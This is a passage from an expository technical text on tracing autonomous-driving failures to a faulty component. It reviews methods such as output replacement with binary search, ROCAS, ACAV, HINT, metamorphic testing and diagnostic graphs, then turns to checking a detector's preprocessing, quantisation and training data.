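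2. Otherwise, they replace one component at a time, in the order perception, prediction, control and localisation (the component that estimates the car's own position). The first replacement that prevents the failure identifies the component.
3. They then look for the decisive message from that component, which they define as the last one at which a correction could still have prevented the failure.

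If the planner is responsible, they look instead for the first planned path that breaks a driving rule. This takes no further runs, because a planned path already contains the car's intended movement.

For the other components, they use a binary search, which halves the range of possible messages with each re-run. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian from image 31 onwards, and the car reaches her at image 60. An engineer first supplies correct object lists from image 30 onwards, and the car stops. It also stops if the correct lists begin at image 45, but hits her if they begin at image 52 or 48. It stops if they begin at image 46 or 47. After six re-runs, the engineer knows that the correct lists had to begin by image 47 to prevent the collision. With correct lists from that image, the tracker confirms the pedestrian at image 49, when the car is 15.3 metres away and needs 15 metres to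 stop. For 1,200 messages, the search takes about 11 re-runs.

The detector's output for image 47 was no worse than its output for image 31. The output for image 47 is decisive only because it soon became too late to brake, and that depends on the car's speed and brakes as much as on the detector. Wan and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a detector often works poorly at a distance and can still recover in time as the car approaches. This is reasonable for assigning the bug, but a developer who wants to retrain the detector also needs the earlier images.

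Timing also varies between runs, so image 47 in one run does not correspond exactly to image 47 in the next. Wan and colleagues therefore group messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration when they were sent. With position steps of 0.2 metres, for example, messages sent at 3.0 and 3.1 metres count as sent in the same state if the speed and acceleration also match.

#### Results on real and injected faults

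They tested the procedure on Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. From 9,711 accepted code changes, they could reconstruct six bugs that made the car fail, and they added two from PlanFuzz, a testing tool. The procedure identified the right component and message for all eight. It took about 17 minutes for the one perception bug and 2 to 4 minutes for each of the seven planning bugs.

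Seven of the eight bugs were planning bugs, so always answering "planner" would have been right almost as often as the procedure was. Only the perception bug tested the one-by-one replacement, and the procedure tries perception first. Most of the bugs came from code changes, so they also provide little evidence of how well the procedure would work on a network that misses people in dark coats even though its code is correct.

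To cover the other components, Wan and colleagues injected errors such as missing objects, wrong speeds and wrong steering commands into the messages. The procedure identified the right component every time and the right message in all but one case. In that case, a control error, it was off by less than a second, possibly because the re-run never passed through the same states as the original. Because they put each error into a single component, these results show only that the procedure works when one component is responsible, which it assumes.

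Once the faulty execution is known, spectrum-based localisation can be used again. In one of the PlanFuzz cases, the car stopped for two obstacles that were both outside its lane. Wan and colleagues had identified one faulty execution of the planner, and PlanFuzz supplied a similar one without the failure. They compared the two and found that 53 lines of code, out of about 400,000, ran only in the faulty execution. These lines included the check of whether the remaining gap was wide enough, which used a fixed safety margin called *obstacle_lat_buffer*.

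### What a disappearing collision proves

The order in the second step matters because replacing a component's output with an idealised one also removes errors passed on from earlier components. Suppose only the detector is at fault. Replacing the predictor's output with the true future paths from the simulator also prevents the collision, because those paths include that of the pedestrian the detector missed. An engineer who replaced the predictor's output first would therefore send the bug to the wrong team. If the engineer replaces the detector's object list first and the collision disappears, that list was at least part of the cause. If the collision persists with a correct object list but disappears with correct paths, something after the detector must be wrong.

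Neither result shows that the other component is free of faults. A predictor may have a defect that causes harm only when it receives a wrong object list, and correcting the list hides that defect. In the Tempe crash, correct labels might have prevented the collision and so hidden the predictor's defect. A fairer substitute for the predictor would calculate the best forecast from the object list the predictor received, including its errors. Engineers have no reference that could supply this forecast for a learned predictor.

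#### Two faults at once

Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian, and the brake controller also applies only half the pressure it should. The car still hits her if the engineer supplies only a correct object list, because it brakes too weakly, or only a perfect controller, because the controller receives no command to brake. Replacing one component at a time therefore doesn't locate the faults. To find such pairs, an engineer has to try combinations. Four replaceable components have 16 combinations, counting the one without any replacement, and ten have 1,024. At one to two minutes per run, testing them all would take about 17 to 34 hours.

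Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single component is responsible, but they consider two independent causes very unlikely. They point to companies whose cars drive up to 18,000 miles between disengagements (when a human takes over). By that figure, the chance of triggering a given bug within one mile is below 1 in 18,000, and the chance of triggering two independent bugs at once is below 1 in 18,000². But, as with redundant detectors, the two causes may not be independent. Rain can impair the detector and lengthen the braking distance at the same time, and a predictor may fail because the detector has given it unusual input.

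Experimental evidence also suggests that several components often err in the same failed run. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two existing testing tools on the driving system Pylot. They attributed a failure to a module only if it was the only one to make errors at any time in the run. By this rule, 47 of the 98 failures from one tool and 190 of the 265 from the other had no single responsible module. These shares overstate how often a failure required two faults, because even a harmless error in another module prevents attribution to a single one. Harmless errors are common. In the same study, prediction errors of half a metre led to a system failure in only 17% of cases.

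Wang and colleagues tested this rule by replacing the responsible module's output with the correct output. This eliminated about 89% of the perception and prediction failures and all of the planning and control failures. In the other 11% or so of perception and prediction failures, correcting the only module with a detected error did not prevent the failure.

#### Substitutes that are too good or do not exist

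For planning, Wang and colleagues used immediate braking in place of an ideal planner. This makes the 100% less impressive, because braking early prevents most collisions with something ahead, whatever caused them. Braking immediately can also be the wrong action, for instance when another car is following closely.

Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by identifying planner faults through elimination, but their procedure also attributes to the planner failures that no component could have prevented. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres in front of a car that needs 15 metres to stop, the collision happens even with perfect perception, prediction, control and localisation, so the procedure attributes it to the planner. An engineer can filter out some of these cases by calculating whether full braking from the first possible moment would have prevented the collision.

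The substitutes for perception and prediction may also contain information that the real components could not have obtained. A simulator's object list can include a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. If the car stops when given this list, the result shows that knowing about her would have prevented the collision, but no detector could have found her in the image. Likewise, a simulator's list of future paths includes the sudden step of someone who had been standing still at the kerb. To make the test fairer, engineers could remove hidden objects from the object list. They could also give the planner several plausible paths, although they would then have to decide which paths are plausible.

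#### When correcting more messages makes things worse

The binary search assumes that correcting more messages never makes the outcome worse. If a correction from image 45 onwards prevents the collision, a correction from image 40 onwards should prevent it as well. This assumption fails when errors are non-monotonic. For example, with correct object lists from image 40 onwards, the planner may have enough room to swerve and hit a parked van, whereas with correct lists only from image 45 onwards, it can only brake, and it stops in time. The search still ends at a message where starting the correction prevents the collision but starting one message later does not. However, there may be several such messages, and the search may not find the last one.

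Random differences between runs are a more ordinary problem. If each re-run has a 5% chance of giving the wrong verdict, the chance that all 11 verdicts are right is only 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. One early mistake sends the search into the wrong half. Wan and colleagues suggest running the scenario several times and combining the results.

### Changing the scene and then the settings

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, do without ideal outputs, and so without an ideal planner. They compare the accident with a nearly identical run in which the same software caused no accident. Their method has four stages:

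1. They replay the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and other road users.
2. They change the scene as little as possible until the accident no longer happens, for example by moving another vehicle slightly. The object they had to change is the trigger.
3. They compare the messages of the two runs and measure what share of the values differs. Starting at the controller, they follow sudden increases in this share back through the system to find the component that deviated first.
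4. They restore the original scene and change the configuration parameters of that component, again as little as possible, until the accident disappears.

Configuration parameters are settings such as the minimum distance for overtaking, and Apollo has 1,114 of them. In both kinds of change, the situation just before the accident has to stay nearly the same, because otherwise the simplest way to prevent the accident would be to keep the car from ever moving.

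A research driving system called LAV once stopped abruptly in a roundabout behind a red truck. One of its networks uses camera images to estimate the probability that the car has to brake, for example for a red light. The truck raised this estimate to about 0.2, and the car braked at anything above 0.1. When Feng and colleagues removed the truck, the car drove on. It also drove on when they kept the truck and raised the threshold to 0.5. Changing the maximum speed made no difference.

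They tested the method on 144 simulated accidents from earlier research, grouped into 12 types, and found a setting responsible for the accidents in 10 of them. In the other two, the system lacked a necessary function, such as avoiding vehicles that approach a stationary car from the side. Narrowing the search to one component removed about 86% of Apollo's settings on average over four main modules. Without this step, a search through all of the settings found nothing within 12 hours. In another case from PlanFuzz, a car would not pass between two stopped vehicles. The method identified *obstacle_lat_buffer*, the same setting that Wan and colleagues had found by a different method.

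ROCAS changes settings but not network weights, so it can identify a threshold as the cause even when a learned component produced the wrong value. In the roundabout, one could equally say that the threshold was too low or that the network mistook a truck for a red light. The second explanation is more convincing given another type of accident, in which LAV stopped for a traffic light that did not apply to it. ROCAS prevented this by raising the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, but a car with that setting might well ignore real red lights.

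To check for new hazards, Feng and colleagues created 200 test cases by slightly varying the original scenes. The car completed more journeys with every changed setting than with the original settings. But the car should not have braked in the original scenes, so slight variations of them probably include few in which it should. Feng and colleagues say that their method can help tune a configuration but not repair it, and that a person still has to work out why the setting mattered.

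The result also depends on which properties of the scene ROCAS can change. It can change a vehicle's colour, among other properties, but only a pedestrian's position, direction and speed. If the car in the braking example hit a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, ROCAS could show that a higher sun or a different pedestrian position would have prevented the collision, but not that a lighter coat would have. For an end-to-end network, ROCAS can identify the trigger but not a component or setting.

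### Dividing responsibility among components

Where several components contribute to a failure, engineers could give each of them a share instead of naming one. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) does this for groups of people or machines that make decisions, with a formula from game theory called the Shapley value. Applied to a chain, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the failure disappears when engineers correct all components in the set *S*, and 0 if it does not. For *n* components, the share of component *i* is

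φᵢ = Σ (|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!) · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. In other words, engineers imagine correcting the components one after another in every possible order, and count how often the failure disappears at the moment they correct component *i*.

When the detector misses the pedestrian and the controller brakes too weakly, the failure disappears only after both are corrected. Each component is corrected second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a share of one half. Other methods can fail in such cases. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compared several of them on tasks with four levels of required coordination between agents. At the second level, two of the methods assigned no blame to any agent, while the total blame assigned by the Shapley value was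 the same at every level.

However, engineers cannot tell from the shares alone what to repair. In the earlier example, preventing the collision required correcting both the missed pedestrian and the weak brakes, and each component got a share of one half. If two faults cause a collision only in combination, correcting either one prevents it, but each component still gets one half. Engineers therefore need the full list of which combinations of corrections prevented the failure.

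Idealised substitutes also distort the shares. If only the detector is at fault, correct object lists prevent the collision, but so do correct predicted paths, because they include the missed pedestrian. The Shapley value then assigns half the responsibility to a predictor that made no error of its own. Checking the detector first avoids this mistake, but the Shapley value averages over all orders, so it ignores the fact that the detector comes before the predictor in the chain.

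Replacing outputs, changing settings and calculating shares all require a scenario that engineers can run again in simulation, but after an incident on a real site they often have only a recording. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) therefore use only the vehicle's recording to investigate incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*.

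## Locating the faulty component from recordings and consistency checks

An engineer can try to reconstruct such an incident in a simulator, but the reconstruction will be missing anything that wasn't recorded. The engineer therefore has to judge from the recorded signals which outputs were wrong and which of those errors mattered.

### What the vehicle has to record

If the car in the braking example hits the pedestrian and its recorder saved only speed and brake pressure, the engineer learns that the car did not brake, but not why. To find the responsible component, the engineer needs much more:

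- **Every message between components**, from the object lists to the brake commands. Each message needs the time of the sensor measurement behind it and the time at which the component sent it.
- **The sensor data.** An empty object list shows that the detector reported nobody. Only the image can show whether the pedestrian was visible.
- **The versions of everything that affects behaviour.** This includes the software, the network's weights, the configuration parameters, the camera calibration and the map, which contained one of the errors in the San Francisco crash.
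- **The memory of components such as the tracker**, or enough earlier messages to rebuild it.

Without both times, an engineer can easily blame the wrong component. Suppose the planner starts at 10.00 seconds and reads an object list that the detector calculated from an image taken at 9.85. A newer list that includes a pedestrian arrives at 10.01, and the planner publishes its path at 10.02. In a log that contains only sending times, the planner appears to have ignored the pedestrian. Recording the identifier of the input that the component used with each output would help even more.

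Images take up far more space than messages. Fifty objects of 100 bytes each, recorded ten times a second, come to 180 megabytes an hour, while uncompressed colour images of 1920 × 1080 pixels at the same rate come to about 224 gigabytes. A practical recorder might store the messages continuously but keep only the last minute of images, about 3.7 gigabytes, unless an event triggers permanent storage. If only a collision triggers it, the images from a near miss are lost, even though the same weakness may have caused it. The recorder also has to continue after the trigger to capture events such as the dragging in San Francisco, which began after the first impact.

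With the recorded images and the right weights, an engineer can rerun the detector and compare its output with the recorded output. The two should match, apart from small rounding differences. If they don't, the engineer should suspect the hardware, the timing or a wrong version before the training. Strong image compression can make this check unreliable, because the network may respond differently to the compressed image.

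### Judging a prediction by what happened next

A recording has one advantage over the live situation, which is that it also contains the next few seconds. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, use these seconds to judge the predictions of the driving software Apollo. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds, the interval at which Apollo's fastest component publishes. If a component sent nothing during a frame, the tool copies its last message.
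2. It cuts the recording wherever the situation changes, for example at a junction, and discards segments in which more than 80% of frames contain nothing relevant.
3. It marks frames that break rules taken from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook, such as a decision to overtake at a junction.
4. For the marked frames, it compares the car's plan with the paths that other road users actually took.

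For the last step, the tool draws a graph with time on one axis and distance along the car's route on the other. The car's plan is a curve in this graph. Another road user is a rectangle that blocks a stretch of the route for a certain time, and the curve has to avoid it. The tool draws the rectangles twice, once from Apollo's predictions and once from the later part of the recording.

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the pedestrian's crossing point and plans to continue at 13.9 metres per second. The predictor predicts that she will stay on the pavement, so the first version of the graph has no rectangle. The later recording shows that she was in the lane from 1.8 to 4 seconds after that moment, so the second version has a rectangle for that period. The car's curve reaches 30 metres after 2.2 seconds, inside that rectangle. The plan would have been safe if the prediction had been right,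 so the tool reports a wrong trajectory prediction.

It can report four other causal events. If the predictor marked the pedestrian as someone to ignore, the event is a wrong priority prediction. If the prediction was right but the curve still meets a rectangle because of a risky decision, such as overtaking, the event is improper behavioural planning. If no such decision was involved, it is unsafe motion planning. If the plan was collision-free but the car did not follow it, the car was out of control, for example because it skidded.

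The second step removed 62% of the recorded time before the accidents and kept 94% of the safety-critical frames. Keeping only the last 8 seconds would have removed 54% of the time and kept 83% of those frames. The last 16 seconds contained 91% of them, so engineers cannot rely on a fixed window to contain the cause.

#### Several events for one accident

Sun and colleagues tried the tool on 110 simulated accidents and found causal events in 103 of them. The other seven were minor scratches. They replayed the 103 accidents to check the reports, but it is harder to tell which event mattered. The tool reported 264 events, an average of 2.6 per accident, counting each type once. It reported a loss of control in all 103 because all the simulated accidents happened in rain or snow, so that event cannot explain why a particular accident happened.

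In one case, the car overtook a vehicle at a junction because it had wrongly predicted the path of a second vehicle. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h, less than 14 metres from the second vehicle. It correctly decided to yield but could no longer do so. The report listed wrong prediction, an improper decision to overtake, unsuitable speed and skidding. Only re-running the case with corrections could show which of these the collision depended on.

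In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues inserted eight faults into the code of Apollo's prediction and planning modules, one at a time, so they knew which module was faulty. They collected 1,206 accidents and counted the event that lasted much longer than the others as the main cause. By this rule, the tool was right in 96% of the accidents with prediction faults and 86% of those with planning faults.

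The rule suited these faults because some of them acted constantly, such as one that made the predictor mark every road user as ignorable. A real error may be brief and still determine the outcome, as the wrong position did in the last fraction of a second before impact in the San Francisco crash. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their injected faults do not reflect real ones.

#### A pedestrian who is not in the recording

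None of the five events is a perception error. The tool takes the "actual" paths from the recorded messages, so they include any errors in the car's own perception. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the dark coat only from image 45 onwards, an engineer can extend her path backwards to estimate where she was in images 31 to 44. If the detector never finds her, both versions of the graph lack her rectangle and the tool has nothing to compare with the car's plan, so the engineer needs the images or another sensor to locate her.

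Missing message fields cause a similar problem. Sun and colleagues applied the tool to Autoware, another open-source driving system, whose messages contained neither the priority of each road user nor the planner's high-level decision. The researchers filled these fields with default values, and the tool could no longer identify wrong priority predictions or improper behavioural planning.

### Testing hypotheses against the recording

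A method based on collisions also cannot explain why a car ran a red light or stayed behind a parked lorry. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* covers such failures with a tool called HINT, which looks for the responsible module in five steps before it turns to the code:

1. HINT aligns the recorded messages in time and finds the violation interval, the period in which the car broke a requirement.
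2. It draws the scene from above, and a language model that can also process images summarises the scene in words.
3. A language model proposes hypotheses about which module was at fault and picks the most promising one.
4. HINT runs a prepared check on the recording for that hypothesis. The check covers whether the module's output follows from its input, whether it fits what later modules did, and whether it makes sense on the map and among the surrounding objects.
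5. The language model decides what role the abnormal output played. It drops the hypothesis if the evidence contradicts it, or makes it more specific and checks again.

To find the violation interval, HINT uses signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on signals over time. A requirement might be that the distance *d*(*t*) to any pedestrian always stays above 1 metre. The margin at each moment is then

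ρ(*t*) = *d*(*t*) − 1

and the violation interval is the time during which ρ is negative. At a distance of 0.4 metres, for example, ρ is −0.6. The interval tells the investigator when the failure became visible, but the error that led to it may have occurred seconds earlier.

#### Four roles of an abnormal output

In the fifth step, HINT separates source faults from three kinds of abnormal output that did not start the failure. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in images 31 to 45 and then finds her, and the car brakes too late. The recording might contain these abnormalities:

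| Abnormal output | Role |
|---|---|
| Object lists without the pedestrian | source fault |
| No predicted path for her | propagated effect |
| Sudden full braking after she is confirmed | compensatory response |
| A false object behind the car for two images | incidental anomaly |

The sudden braking is probably the most noticeable of the four, so an investigator who looked only for unusual signals might start with the planner, even though the planner was reacting correctly to late information.

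A real Apollo bug shows the same difficulty. The car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. Its planner waited because the predictor forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. The fault was in the predictor, where a wrong filter condition removed plausible paths for nearby vehicles and left a worse one, and the effect propagated to the planner.

#### Eight of nine bugs

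The evaluation used 63 injected faults and 9 real bugs from Apollo's history. For each case, the researchers put a faulty function into the latest version of Apollo and kept the case only if the original version passed the scenario and the altered version failed it. HINT identified the right module for 8 of the 9 real bugs (88.9%). Without the summary of the scene, it identified 3 of 9, and half of the attempts ran out of time.

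Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 52% and almost 100%. Five of the nine bugs were in the planning module, so always answering "planning" would have been right five times. HINT did better than this strategy, Sun and colleagues' tool, and a rule that flags any module whose output breaks its own specification. The comparison with Sun and colleagues' tool is somewhat unfair, since they built it for collisions.

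The injected faults were code errors, such as reversed conditions, missing safety checks and wrong thresholds. There were 19 in control, 25 in planning and 19 in prediction. None was in perception, so the result does not show whether HINT could trace a failure to a trained perception network. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* says that extending the benchmark to perception would require reproducible failures with reliable labels.

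More data might not be enough to locate the fault. HINT checks whether a module's output follows from its input. An engineer can usually do this for the planner using the object list and the map. The detector is harder to check because its input is an image, and deciding whether an empty object list follows from that image requires looking for the pedestrian, the task the detector failed at. A language model that can process images could also look for her, but it would be a second detector and would have its own misses.

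HINT also assumes that each failure is mainly caused by one faulty module, and its evaluation included only failures that occurred within five seconds of the faulty behaviour.

### Checking a component without the right answer

Engineers can test a detector on a recorded image that nobody has labelled. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the image, it should normally still find her in a slightly darker copy. This rule is an example of a metamorphic relation, which states how a component's output should change, or stay the same, when its input changes in a known way.

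Chowdhury and D’Souza (2026), in *SETA*, use metamorphic relations to compare the components of a chain with several networks. They need to run the components again, but they do not need to repeat the drive. Their method runs the chain on the original image and on an altered copy. For each run, it records which components were active and what each received and passed on, in the form of a tree that branches wherever one component calls several others. It then matches the two trees and checks every component's relations. A component *i* gets the score

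*S*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₁ · *M*ᵢ₂ · … · *M*ᵢₙ

where each *M* is 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it does not. One broken relation is therefore enough to give the component a score of 0.

They applied this to a vision system for a driverless railway maintenance vehicle. A detector finds objects along the track, and five classifiers add details, such as the speed limit on a sign. The detector calls a classifier only when it finds the matching kind of object. The relations require the detector to find no new objects in the altered image and to call no additional classifiers. Objects that remain must keep their labels, and their boxes must overlap with the original boxes by more than 90%. A classifier must give the same answer as it did for the original image.

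As stated, these relations do not cover the error in the braking example. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the original image and nothing in the altered one, it passes, because its empty list contains no new objects and no moved boxes. To catch the miss, engineers would need a relation that requires every pedestrian in the original list to remain in the list after a mild alteration.

Even that relation tests consistency and not correctness, since a detector that misses the pedestrian in both images is still consistent. After a crash, an engineer could instead brighten the recorded image step by step. If the pedestrian then appears in the object list, the detector's output depended on brightness, which is evidence that helps identify the triggering condition.

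#### When the earliest violation is not the cause

The simplest way to use these checks is to follow the chain from the sensor and blame the first component that breaks a relation. Chowdhury and D'Souza say their method finds the earliest point of failure, but they warn that blaming the first component to fail can be misleading. This happens in at least three situations.

The earliest violation of a consistency relation may be harmless. If the detector reports a false object in one image and the tracker discards it, a later collision must have another cause, even though the detector was the first component to violate a relation.

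The first harmful error may also be too small to break a relation. Suppose the detector calculates a pedestrian's distance from the height of her box in the image. At 30 metres, an alteration makes the box 5% shorter and 5% narrower. The boxes overlap by 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%, so the detector passes. But the calculated distance is now 31.6 metres. If the previous image gave the right distance 0.1 seconds earlier, a tracker that uses only these two images gets the speed wrong by 16 metres per second. The tracker is the first component to break a relation, although it calculated correctly from what it received.

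In a closed loop, "earliest" also depends on where the investigator starts. If braking tilts the camera and the detector then misjudges a distance, the detector's error is the first in that image's pass through the chain, but the braking came from the previous pass.

Chowdhury and D’Souza's algorithm therefore does not stop at the first violation. It counts how often each component deviates in failed runs:

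*FC*ᵢ = failed runs in which component *i* deviates / all failed runs

It then divides each value by the sum over all components, so the resulting shares add up to 1. If the detector deviates in 80 of 100 failed runs and a classifier in 40, their shares are 0.67 and 0.33.

A "failed run" here means only that some component broke a relation, whether or not the vehicle did anything dangerous. The algorithm also adds to a component's count when that component was active in only one of the two runs. For example, if fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the speed-sign classifier never runs in the altered version. If that run counts as failed, the classifier's count goes up because the detector missed the sign.

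#### The railway results

Chowdhury and D’Souza altered images from a public set of railway scenes with simulated weather, blur and noise. Only two of the five classifiers were ever called. The published scores include these:

| Alteration | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
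| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Every row should add up to 1 under the formula, but none does, so an engineer cannot treat the numbers as shares of responsibility. They may still be useful for ranking the components. The detector ranks first for all ten published alterations, perhaps partly because it has to satisfy several relations, including the strict rule on overlap, while a classifier has to satisfy only one.

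Nobody had planted a fault in the railway system, so the experiment cannot show whether the ranking was right. Chowdhury and D'Souza separately used the method to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers that work side by side, and each estimate was within two percentage points of the true value. Those classifiers do not pass outputs to one another, so the results are little evidence of how well the method traces errors along a chain. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their scores as correlational.

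### Comparing components with one another

A car with several sensors allows another kind of check, which needs no labels or altered images. If the camera detector reports an empty road and the lidar detector reports a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, organise such comparisons in a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the components and outputs it checks. They count any wrong output as a failure, even if the network that produced it runs as designed.

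The list of all test results is called the syndrome. Let *f*ᵢ be 1 if component *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. In the simplest version of the method, a program looks for the smallest number of wrong components that could have produced the syndrome:

minimise Σᵢ *f*ᵢ, subject to every test result being possible for these values of *f*

#### Three detectors

Suppose a car has separate camera, lidar and radar detectors, and three tests compare them in pairs. A test passes if both detectors are right and fails if exactly one is wrong. If both are wrong, it passes only if they make the same mistake.

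| Wrong detectors | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| Camera | fail | fail | pass |
| Lidar | fail | pass | fail |
| Radar | pass | fail | fail |
| Camera and lidar, different mistakes | fail | fail | fail |
| Camera and radar, different mistakes | fail | fail | fail |
| Camera and radar, same mistake | fail | pass | fail |

If at most one detector is wrong, each case has its own syndrome, so the tests show which detector, if any, is wrong. If two are wrong, the tests can't show which two, because when all three tests fail, any two of the detectors may be wrong, or all three.

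The last row is worse because it is identical to the row for the lidar alone. If the camera and radar detectors both miss the pedestrian and only the lidar detector finds her, the smallest explanation is that the lidar detector has reported a person who isn't there. The method then wrongly identifies the lidar detector as the faulty component.

Antonante and colleagues express the limit as a general condition, using an idea from earlier research on computers whose processors test each other. Let Syn(*A*) be all the syndromes that a set *A* of wrong components can produce. A system is κ-diagnosable, meaning that the tests always identify up to κ wrong components, if and only if

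Syn(*A*) ∩ Syn(*B*) = ∅

for any two different sets *A* and *B* with at most κ members each. The three detectors satisfy this for κ = 1 but not for κ = 2.

A car would need five detectors to identify two wrong ones with pairwise tests of this kind. With four, the two wrong detectors could make the same mistake and agree with each other, just as the two right ones do. With five, the three right ones always agree, and the two wrong ones can't form a group that large. In general, identifying κ wrong detectors takes 2κ + 1 detectors.

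The guarantee also depends on the tests. Real tests need tolerances, and a test that accepts moderate differences in position may pass even when one detector is wrong. In that case, the camera detector can be wrong while all three tests pass, so they are not guaranteed to identify even one wrong detector. Antonante and colleagues describe such tests as the easiest to build, and assumed them when applying the smallest-set method in their experiments.

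#### The smallest explanation and the likeliest one

Blaming the smallest set of components is sensible if errors are rare and independent, but detectors may fail together because the same situations cause errors in several of them. Suppose the camera and radar detectors both miss a pedestrian in 3 of 1,000 approaches, while the lidar detector alone reports a pedestrian who isn't there in 1 of 1,000. When only the lidar detector reports a pedestrian, blaming it would be wrong three times out of four.

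Antonante and colleagues also offer a version that looks for the likeliest set of wrong components, with probabilities learned from data. In their main model, each test has a probability *p*_d of detecting a given error and a probability *p*_a of a false alarm. With *p*_d = 0.9 and *p*_a = 0.02 for both detectors, a comparison passes with these probabilities:

- Both detectors right: 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96
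- One detector wrong: 0.1 × 0.98 ≈ 0.10
- Both detectors wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

In this model, two wrong detectors are the least likely to pass a consistency check. But detectors that miss the same pedestrian are the most likely to pass, because their empty lists agree perfectly. Engineers can correct this by using other probabilities in the framework, but they need recordings of joint misses to estimate them. Antonante and colleagues also trained graph neural networks on labelled examples to identify the wrong components from the syndrome.

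#### Components that depend on each other

A later component in the chain is a poor substitute for an independent sensor. Antonante and colleagues give an example with a camera detector, a lidar detector and a fusion component that combines their lists of detections. One test compares the camera list with the lidar list, and another compares the camera list with the fused list. If both tests fail and only one of the three components is wrong, the camera detector must be the faulty one.

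If the camera detector is wrong and the fusion component passes its mistake on, the camera detector's output disagrees with the lidar detector's but agrees with the fused list. The smallest explanation is then that only the lidar detector is wrong, because the true explanation involves two wrong outputs. To avoid this misdiagnosis, engineers can add what they know about the chain to the graph, for example that a wrong input makes a wrong fused list likely.

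Tests can also compare outputs over time. Under one rule that Antonante and colleagues take from earlier work, an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 must still be classified as a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, in the next five images. A similar rule would probably have flagged the changing labels in the Tempe crash while the car was still approaching the pedestrian, but it would not have flagged a detector that missed her in every image.

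Antonante and colleagues tested their methods on Apollo's obstacle detection in the driving simulator LGSVL, recreating several realistic kinds of perception failure. Some of their algorithms identified the failures more accurately than common alternatives, and in realistic scenarios the warnings came early enough to stop the car before an accident. The calculation typically took less than 5 milliseconds, so a car could run such a diagnosis while driving and save the result with its recording. Antonante and colleagues leave open how the car should respond once the diagnosis shows which detector is probably wrong.

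## Locating and repairing the fault inside an AI component

Suppose the car has hit the pedestrian in the dark coat, and in simulation the collision no longer happens when engineers replace the detector's object lists with correct ones. The detector's misses were therefore a cause of the collision, but its developers still don't know what to change. The misses may come from the training data, the training program, the code that prepares the images, the conversion of the network for the car's processor, the operating conditions the developers assumed, or the requirement.

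### Checking each possible site

The quickest checks compare two versions of the same calculation. Preprocessing code resizes each image and rescales its pixel values before the detector receives it. Developers often write this code once for training and again for the car, so an engineer can run the recorded image through both versions and compare the results. Suppose the coat has a brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, the wall behind it has 30, and the car's version sets everything below 32 to zero. The coat and the wall then look identical. If the detector finds the pedestrian with the training version but not the car's, the preprocessing is at fault. If both versions produce the same numbers, the engineer can rule out a mismatch, but not a mistake common to both.

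The engineer can use a similar comparison to check whether numerical conversion caused the fault. Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and then convert it to 8-bit numbers, which the car's processor handles faster. If neighbouring 8-bit values are 0.1 apart, a signal of 0.04 rounds to zero. The engineer gives the original and converted networks the same preprocessed image. Suppose the original network gives the pedestrian a confidence score of 0.52, the converted network gives her 0.47, and the detector reports only objects that score above 0.5. The conversion then caused this miss, but the original network nearly missed her too, so the engineer should still examine the training.

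To check for missing training data, developers can first count the images of people in dark coats at dusk. A low count is only a clue. To confirm it, they can retrain the detector with 2,000 more of these images and, separately, with 2,000 more ordinary images, since any extra data may help a little. They should repeat both retrainings with several random starting values because results vary between runs. If the miss rate on new images of people in dark coats falls from 40% to 10% with the first set and hardly changes with the second, the training data had too few of these images.

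Even if there are enough images, the labels may be wrong, because human annotators can overlook the same people that the detector misses. To check, two people can relabel a sample of the dusk images without seeing the existing labels. If the old labels left out 15% of pedestrians in dark coats but only 1% of the others, the detector learned to treat some pedestrians in dark coats as background. An accuracy test can hide this fault if the same annotators labelled the test images, because a miss counts as correct wherever they also overlooked the pedestrian.

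To check the training procedure, developers can run the detector on its own training images. If it misses many correctly labelled people in dark coats in those images, the procedure probably did not make good use of the data. Training may have stopped too early, or the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, may give rare cases too little weight. The network may also be too small. If the detector finds nearly everyone in the training images but misses similar people in new ones, a gap in the data is more likely.

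Tools can search a training program for such mistakes, but with mixed success. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, tested several on programs with artificial and real faults, including wrong loss functions, learning rates and preprocessing. The tools found at most 31% of the faults on average when judged against one known correction for each program, and at most 61% when other corrections that worked as well or better were also accepted. The language model GPT-4 found 91%, although the researchers had to translate its free-text answers into fault types by hand.

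The engineer should compare the conditions in the recording with the operating conditions the developers specified for the detector. If they specified at least 50 lux of light and the street had 12, the car was using the detector outside its limits, and the fault lies in whatever allowed that. If the specification covers 12 lux, the engineer should also check the test records, because the developers may never have tested the detector in such low light.

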